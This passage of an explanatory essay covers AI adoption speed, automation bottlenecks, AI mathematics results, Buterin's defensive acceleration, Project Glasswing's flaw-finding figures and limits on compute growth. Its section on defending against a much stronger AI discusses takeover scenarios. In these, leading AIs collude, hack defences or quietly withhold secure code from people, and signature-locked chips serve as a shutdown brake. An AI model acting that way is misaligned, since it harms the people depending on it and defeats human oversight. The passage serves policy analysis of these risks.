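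In the keynote, Narayanan said the last and slowest stage comes after people have begun to use a technology, when firms have to reorganise around it. He thinks this has hardly begun even in software. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation, write the new software and train the staff, though managers would still have to agree and regulators would have to allow it.

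Adoption so far has been wide but fairly shallow. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

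These figures are consistent with AI spreading slowly, but they would look much the same in the early years of a fast spread. They are also a poor guide to what would happen if AI stopped needing supervision, because that need is presumably why many of today's users limit their use.

### Why one slow step holds up the rest

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI makes nine of them instant but can't help with the tenth. The job now takes one hour. It goes ten times faster, and no improvement in AI's performance on the first nine hours can make it go any faster than that. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

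greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the job that AI leaves untouched

| Share of the job that AI makes instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times |
| Half | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| All of it | No limit |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply this reasoning to office work, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A software engineer decides what to build, writes and debugs the code, then tests it, fits it into the customer's systems and takes responsibility for it. AI shortens the middle step, which Narayanan estimates was only about a third of the work before AI. By the table above, even if AI did this step instantly, the whole job would be only 1.5 times faster.

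The economists' evidence on programmers fits this rather well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. If coding is a third of the job and goes 2.8 times faster, while the other two thirds stay the same, the whole job should go

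1 ÷ (⅔ + ⅓ ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.27 times faster

That is close to the 30 percent they measured. The match is probably partly luck, since 180 percent was the top of their range and coding activity isn't quite the same as coding speed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed didn't rise, so there was no obvious fall in quality. This is a better result than sceptics might have expected. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared "modest". But a pull request is an intermediate step in producing software, so the study doesn't establish that customers received twice as much useful software. Developers told to double their output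 may also have split their work into smaller pull requests.

When work becomes cheaper, demand for it can also grow. Narayanan notes that cash machines let banks afford more branches, which needed human tellers, and that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would replace them. He also says translator employment has been more or less stable, although in 2025 he and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, agreed in June that the data still didn't support the idea that AI was causing mass unemployment.

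Under the bottleneck argument, a job could change fairly slowly for years and then very quickly once AI learned to do the last part, which is awkward for anyone who uses the argument to predict gradual change. Moving from 90 to 99 percent automation makes a job up to ten times faster again, and automating the last 1 percent removes the limit altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the outer layers of the sandwich resisting better AI, and they say explicitly that greater capability alone won't overcome that resistance. This is plausible for legal responsibility or a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years, but much less obvious for planning or testing a program.

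### What the mathematicians' summer did to the argument

In his July keynote, Narayanan made a claim about AI creativity that soon looked wrong. He said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the famous discoveries in which a scientist finds a surprising connection between unrelated fields, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. He illustrated AI's lack of creativity with a quip by Dwarkesh Patel.

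His position was already becoming outdated. *AI versus mathematics?* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that from about mid-May it was clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that one mathematician compared this to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. In October OpenAI released papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November Levent Alpöge used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years (Kanjilal, 2026, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*).

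Patel has since dropped his earlier doubts. Two years ago he asked Dario Amodei why language models, trained on so much text about so many fields, never connected ideas across them to make discoveries. He now says they do this constantly in mathematics.

Narayanan had also said in the keynote that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can check. The results in mathematics are consistent with that claim, since proofs are among the easiest results to check. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. But the results are strong evidence against Narayanan's view that checking couldn't produce creative connections.

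These results are weaker evidence against slow adoption. In *The Mathocalypse*, a reaction to the October release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. He is sure that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in the papers, and he wants people to keep doing that work, though he recognises that others might hand it to AI as well. So far, AI has changed mathematics much faster than the new results have affected anything outside it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

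Another of their predictions is still useful as a test. In 2025 they wrote that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks, because so much depends on chance. If AI clearly beat the best teams at either task, their view that human abilities have few important biological limits would be hard to defend.

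### Patel's reply to the sceptics

Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models are less useful because they learn poorly, and he still thinks so. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he expects superintelligence by 2030.

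His argument is that AI doesn't need to be good at every job to become good at AI research, and that better AI research will then fix the other weaknesses:

1. AI research has many results that a computer can check. For example, a researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game.
2. Improvements found on one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.
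3. AI that is very good at this research could therefore fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year.
4. After that year, models would be about as generally capable as people, including at learning, and would soon overtake them at everything.

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so Patel is imagining about six years of progress in one.

Cindy Wu, a critic he answers, says he skips the hardest part. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that measures the ability they want and that AI can't raise by cheating. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. This work also takes data, which may be slow to collect.

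Patel replies that AI specialists already produce most of the improvements in data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using perhaps as much as $100,000 worth of computing. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, neither of which requires a lawyer's or a nurse's expertise.

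This is a good answer for published text, which is what they studied, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about knowledge that nobody has written down. A better filter can't recover how a particular hospital handles its handovers. Patel would presumably say that an AI that learns as quickly as a person could pick this up at the hospital, as a new nurse does. His case therefore depends heavily on whether automated research can produce such an AI within a few years.

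Narayanan denies that it would follow automatically. In the keynote he treated self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. Even with a perfect theory of cancer, for example, researchers would still have to run clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. But he also says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as self-improving AI, and Patel predicts such a break.

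### What they want done

People who expect full automation to take decades don't agree on a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects and to build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan condenses the advice to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". He also rejects the race with China as a reason to hurry, because he doesn't think any single breakthrough will give one country the economic gains.

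The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published in May 2026, accepts that slow adoption doesn't protect people from misuse, because an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adapt before causing harm. It still opposes broad restrictions on which models companies can release, arguing that rivals can match the leading models within months, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules to gain even a little time.

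Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and in 2025 he and his Mechanize co-founders argued for speeding it up. Narayanan calls the prospect of AI owning companies and hiring and firing people "already dystopian", even if the AI does exactly what its developers intended.

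## The case for building defences first

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience because they expect AI to change society slowly. Vitalik Buterin recommends much the same work, but he thinks making the world less vulnerable is worth trying "regardless of how the next 5-10 years of AI go".

Buterin (2023) first made this case in *My techno-optimism*, published that November, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to a good direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate spent decades paying for research.

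### Sorting technologies

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) depends on being able to tell whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to defend them. Buterin divides defensive technologies into four fields.

| Field | Threat | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, solar power with batteries |
| Biology | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, waste-water monitoring, faster vaccines |
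| Computer security | Hacking | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate each program |
| Public information | Scams and propaganda | Community Notes, prediction markets |

The last two fields differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that a person who breaks into someone else's bank account is a thief, but people often disagree about whether a political claim is false, so any central censor would be taking sides. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, avoids this by publishing notes that users from across the political spectrum rate as helpful.

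The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. Similarly, if software is secure, the police have less reason to spy on everyone to catch hackers. He distrusts safety plans that give a small group great power and rely on it to behave well.

Some technologies are hard to classify. Buterin says nuclear weapons favour attackers while nuclear power favours neither side, though the two share much of their science.

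### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the basic principle, differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. In biology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective equipment to arrive before new weapons. The Mechanize founders also think such technologies are unstoppable, but they believe their order of arrival is largely fixed.

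A 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, described three ways in which one technology can reduce the risks of another. It can make the risky technology safer, as screening software does for machines that print DNA. It can limit the damage, as a vaccine does. Or it can replace the risky technology, as wind power replaces coal. Buterin credits the paper, and his main addition is that defences shouldn't concentrate power.

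### How long defences take to build

Defences are useful only if they are in place when the danger arrives, so this plan depends heavily on the date of human-level AI. The table compares rough building times with a three-year and a twenty-year timeline. The time to patch a flaw is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that its Mythos model found. The other figures are approximations from past projects.

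| Defence | Time needed | With three years | With twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one serious software flaw | Two weeks | Enough for many rounds | Enough to replace much old code |
| Shared fact-checking | Two years for Community Notes, from first trial to worldwide use | Just enough | Ample |
| Vaccine for a new disease | 11 months for Covid, often ten years or more | Enough only at emergency speed | Enough |
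| More secure chips in most data centres | Two or three years to design, then about five to replace old machines | Design only | Enough for two generations |
| Cleaner air in most buildings | 15 to 20 years, if owners replace equipment as it wears out | About a sixth of buildings | Nearly all |

Nobody can start on a vaccine before the disease exists, but people can build the factories and the testing system in advance.

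A half-built defence can still help. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quick testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by half as much again:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18-fold

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, so the outbreak would die out. But Buterin's range is 10- to 20-fold, and a 10-fold cut would leave measles spreading.

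Now suppose AI arrives in three years, when only a sixth of buildings have the new equipment. If people spend their time evenly across buildings, cleaner air cuts transmission by only about an eighth. Even with the testing and immune defences fully ready, the total reduction is about fivefold. That would stop the original strain of Covid, which each infected person passed to about three others, but not measles or an equally contagious engineered virus.

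Buterin replies that such building times describe a world without superhuman AI. *AI 2027* has the leading AI covering the prairies with factories by 2030. If it can do that, he argues, the second-strongest AI can install filters and sensors. This criticism of the scenario is fair, but it assumes that the second-strongest AI is nearly as strong and acts in people's interests. It also doesn't address dangers that arrive before AI can speed up construction. Buterin acknowledges that he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and that his arguments become more compelling the longer it takes.

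### Liability and a hardware brake

Buterin's first essay hardly discussed how to slow anything down. Safety advocates told him that his plan would be fine if there were fifty years to carry it out, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this the most compelling argument against the first essay. He then considers what rules he would support if AI risk were high and the danger might be only five years away.

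Buterin starts with legal liability, which David Sacks also prefers to an approval regime. Buterin would put it mainly on users, since they decide what the AI does. Because some users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. His most unusual proposal is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do serious harm. A hospital or power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers before anyone attacked them.

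If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a temporary brake on hardware. Its terms are as follows:

- Governments would gain the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time.
- New industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three digital signatures each week.
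- Three major international bodies would issue the signatures, and at least one would have no military ties.
- The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could stop most machines and exempt a favoured company or army.
- Consumer devices would be exempt.

Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop the hardware by withholding its signature. That makes an emergency shutdown easy, but one body could also stop the hardware by mistake or for political gain.

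Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 90 percent cut in compute would undo about one year of growth, and a 99 percent cut about two. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He calls the cut a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The idle chips would also create a hardware overhang when the cut ended.

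The brake would also take years to put in place. If total computing power tripled every year and every new chip had the lock from today, old chips without it would still make up a ninth of the total after two years, so the brake could stop 89 percent of computing power. Reaching 99 percent would take a little over four years. Designing the lock and negotiating the agreement would add to this, so if human-level AI is three years away, governments would have to start almost at once.

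By July 2025, Buterin was arguing more firmly for slowing down. He wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to delay it. *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* (2026), a summary of a later statement, describes him as rejecting "work on AGI" as undifferentiated acceleration. He would rather use AI for things such as private personal tools and checking code.

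### Project Glasswing

Software security is the best test of defensive acceleration so far, because defenders got a strong model before the public did. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the possible flaws that the model had rated serious in those projects. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were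 real and serious.

Repairs to the open-source projects have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public figures from September and November. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic. The numbers of flaws reported to maintainers (the people who look after a project) are from the company's September review and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

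| Open-source flaws | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

The ledger's count of fixes is probably too low. Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, more than double the number in its ledger. By the end of November Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products.

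Even on the higher figures, fixes lag far behind reports. If both dashboard counts measure the same thing, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in about twelve weeks, or 17 a week, while the AI was reporting nearly 1,500 possible flaws a week. At 17 a week, maintainers would need about five years to repair the flaws Anthropic has already reported to them. If human-level AI arrived in three years, many of those flaws would still be unrepaired.

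People are the bottleneck at two stages. Reviewers have to check that each flaw is real, and by October they had got through only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request a free scan, but they have to check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided.

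Someone then has to write, test and release each repair. Companies do this much faster for their own code. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. The difference suggests that open-source software mainly lacks people with the time and authority to accept repairs.

A known flaw is still dangerous until users install the fix, and anyone with a similar model may find it independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore gives maintainers 30 days before the company publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the deadlines changed because AI has made rediscovery more likely. The shorter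 deadlines may make maintainers work faster, but they don't increase the number of maintainers.

Early access to a model therefore protects people only if it lasts as long as the repairs take. Glasswing's head start let defenders find thousands of flaws but, at least in open-source software, was far too short for them to fix most of those flaws. There has been little visible damage so far. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, though successful early repairs would also keep the number low.

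Buterin expects defenders to win in software in the long run. Once everyone has a superhuman tool for finding flaws, developers can run it before they release a program, leaving attackers little to find. Anthropic expects something similar, but warns of a risky period before then. Code already in use contains a backlog of flaws, and a later date for human-level AI would give developers time to fix them.

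### Defences as weapons

Glasswing also illustrates a common objection to defensive acceleration, that attackers can use the same tools as defenders. A program that finds flaws in software is useful to thieves as well as developers. Even a patch can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to learn what was wrong and then target people who haven't updated. In biology, some researchers make viruses more dangerous to prepare for them, and Buterin thinks this kind of work may have caused the Covid pandemic.

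He has a good reply for part of his list, since air filters and notes correcting false claims are very hard to turn into weapons. With flaw-finders, he sees the danger as an attacker having a superhuman tool that defenders lack, so he wants defenders everywhere to have access. That is a reason to share the tools beyond Glasswing's 50 partners, but doing so before the repairs are finished would also give more attackers access. A defender with a long backlog of repairs may be better off, at least for a while, if fewer people have the tool.

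### Against a much stronger AI

Defences that work against human hackers might fail against a superintelligence. Buterin lists three conditions for his to hold:

1. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security.
2. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once.
3. It mustn't control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

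In *AI 2027*, the most capable AIs end up on the same side. Critics of his essay point out that people in that world would depend on those AIs to design the filters, vaccines and secure software, and the AIs could do the job badly. They also doubt that people would get a second attempt. Smog and ozone loss built up over decades, which left time to respond, but a sudden attack might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

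Buterin argues that even if people aren't guaranteed to win, a good chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position. He also says that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AI that can write secure code may withhold it from its victims.

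His defences therefore need several AIs of similar strength that don't all work together, so he opposes racing to build one well-behaved AI ahead of China. If that AI were badly aligned, nobody else would be strong enough to resist it. His approach looks most promising if AI improves gradually and many groups keep up, and weakest if one company's system improves itself far beyond the rest within months.

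### Who pays

Much defensive work has no obvious customer. A building owner who cleans the air protects every visitor and the people they later meet, but can charge few of them for it. Nielsen (2023) objected in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin hadn't explained what market changes would steer investment towards defence.

Buterin's main answer is new ways to share out donations. One is quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people who each give $1 earn their project

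(100 × √1)² = $10,000

while one person who gives $100 earns

(√100)² = $100

A central fund makes up the difference, as far as its money allows. The formula rewards projects that many people value, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time, and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

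Buterin has also paid for some defences himself. In 2021 he unexpectedly received a fortune in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and used it to fund a Covid relief effort in India and later Balvi, which began with about $100 million. Balvi supports open-source work on vaccines, air quality and early detection of epidemics. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First runs a programme for companies with defensive products. 80,000 Hours promoted the programme alongside its interview with Buterin.

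AI companies and their foundations have larger sums. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and resilience to AI, without saying how much would go to each. Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which support the people doing the repairs.

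## Whether computing capacity can keep growing, and what the growth buys

Forecasters who expect human-level AI soon usually assume that AI companies will keep adding computing power about as fast as they have since 2020. Erdil expects that growth to slow, which is a large part of why his date is later. Readers can check both assumptions against fairly good public data on chips, data centres and spending.

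### How fast hardware is growing

The main figures are in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November. It measures the computing power of large sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| Measure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All the calculation that goes into one leading language model | Up 5 times a year since 2020 |
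| New computing capacity | Combined power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | Up 2.5 times a year since 2024, about 6 times in 2023 |
| Performance per dollar | Computing power that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys | Up 49% a year since 2023 |
| Training cost | What a developer pays to train one leading model | Up 3.5 times a year |
| Largest data centre | Computing power at one site | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with a site of 3.7 million expected by January 2028 |

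Some of these figures are firmer than others. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to six each year. In spring 2026, the largest training run whose size it knew was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the estimate of fivefold annual growth is partly an extrapolation from older data.

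Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Epoch AI estimates the yearly gain at 36 to 66 percent, based on the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, but real workloads can run much slower. Growth in new capacity may have slowed a little further since 2024, though Epoch AI can't yet distinguish this from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

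The figures can be combined. Growth in the computing power sold equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, so spending on chips must be growing by about

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7 times a year

That agrees with the financial reports of the large cloud companies, whose capital spending has been rising about 70 percent a year. The same calculation for a single model gives 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4, close to the measured rise in training costs. Better chips therefore explain only about a quarter of the growth in training compute (on a logarithmic scale), and bigger budgets explain the rest.

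Training runs are also growing faster than the world's stock of chips. Total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest run grows fivefold, its share of the total rises by

5 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.9 times a year

If a training run used 2 percent of the world's AI computing power this year and that share nearly doubled every year, a run would need about 53 percent in five years and all of it in six. The 2 percent is an illustration, and the real limit would come sooner because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

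Developers have eased the problem by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On present trends, developers would reach that length around 2027. Until then, increasing training compute fivefold each year requires only about 3.6 times as many chips (or their equivalent) running at once, but after that it requires five times as many.

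The leading companies can still expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips from other users. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers used less than half. In an Epoch AI scenario, the top two start at 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent after five. It could happen faster, judging by the latest spending figures, since Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Once the two companies have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones.

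The largest data centres may already be falling behind their recent growth trend. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings would take it from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 6 million by January 2028, but the largest site Epoch knows of for that date is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. However, companies may have unannounced plans, and they can spread a training run over several sites.

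### Power, chips, money and time

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year from 2019. The leading system in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts. A year later the largest site had about 1.1 gigawatts of power, and the power of the largest site has lately been doubling every ten months. At that pace, one site would need about 30 gigawatts by spring 2030, as much as New York State uses now.

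Nobody is likely to build that in one place. Power will therefore probably limit individual sites in the late 2020s, well before it limits total computing capacity, since companies can build wherever electricity is available. A large power station takes two to three years to build, no longer than a very large data centre.

Chips are already scarce. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the cost of a given amount of computing has usually fallen about 30 percent a year. Yet between December 2025 and July 2026 the price of renting an H100 rose by half, even though much better chips were on sale. He attributes this partly to slow growth in the number of machines that print chips, which is only about 20 percent a year. AI computing power has grown far faster because each new chip design does more calculation and because manufacturers have presumably shifted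 more production to AI. They can't keep shifting production once AI takes up most of it.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, 1,800 times as many as Grok 4's training used. If training runs grow fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale in early 2030, a little under five years after Grok 4's release. The estimate ranged from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations, which corresponds to dates from late 2028 to spring 2031.

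Making a finished AI chip also requires fast memory and a factory that can package it with the processor. In 2025 both were in shorter supply than the processors themselves, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Despite the shortage, the world's capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power.

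People in the industry disagree about whether a lack of money will limit the growth of computing capacity. In November 2025 Anthropic, which then had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue, announced a plan to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion in loans for the plan, of which $34.5 billion paid for Google-designed chips and about $15 billion for five data centres. Broadcom and Google, which gain from the sales, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders who lack Broadcom's protection and are last in line for repayment charge 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

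The Information disagrees, arguing that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and puts the total cost by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI is describing 2026 and The Information is describing the rest of the decade. The lenders in the Anthropic deal hope to repeat it for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion, and Broadcom can back only a limited amount of other companies' debt. The big cloud companies were also on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in, so they will need to borrow too.

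Time may be the hardest constraint on computing growth to overcome. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimated how long each stage of expansion takes.

| What has to happen | Size of investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
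| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold one, see what it earns and then decide about the next. If each tenfold step takes about a year longer than the last, they wait longer to see what each one earns. Epoch AI calculated that a company on OpenAI's path would own $1 trillion worth of computing equipment around 2035 instead of 2030.

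Fifteen months later, that slowdown isn't visible in the leading companies' budgets. Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2 times a year in dollar terms, but OpenAI's spending has since been growing threefold a year. Builders have also worked faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Anthropic saved time by using several developers at once. But nobody has yet needed $300 billion worth of new chip factories, so the longest delays in the table remain untested.

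### The argument that growth must slow around 2030

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* concludes from these limits that developers will either reach human-level AI by about 2030 or see progress slow considerably. AI progress has depended on exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers, and neither can keep growing at the current rate much beyond that date.

Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs more training compute than anyone has used, but has no idea how much more. She gives each further tenfold increase a 10 percent chance of being the one that suffices. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers cover 0.7 of a tenfold increase annually, so the chance of reaching human-level AI is about 7 percent a year. If budgets stop growing and only chips improve, they cover 0.17 of a tenfold increase a year, and the chance drops to 1.7 percent.

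So the chance in any one year is four times higher before the slowdown than after it. This doesn't make human-level AI likely by 2030. If growth continues through 2030 and then drops at once, the forecaster's total for 2027 to 2030 is

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25 percent

and at the slower rate she doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2054. Had she given each tenfold increase a 30 percent chance, she would reach 61 percent by the end of 2030. The slowdown determines the shape of her forecast, with a peak in the next few years and a long tail, but her opening guess determines whether the median falls on the peak or in the tail. Two people can agree completely about chips and still be decades apart.

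The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar calculation. It predicts that funding will support the current pace only until about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. Epoch AI's figures give much the same result, since training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020 and would take 23 years to do so again at 49 percent a year.

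Whether the slowdown comes depends heavily on revenue. If AI investment reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and keeps growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, it will be nearly $5 trillion in 2030 and $14 trillion in 2032, or about an eighth of today's world output. If the leading companies could no longer take over chips from other users and still wanted to quadruple their compute every year, investment would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year. It would then reach almost $20 trillion by 2030, more than an economy growing at a normal rate could pay for.

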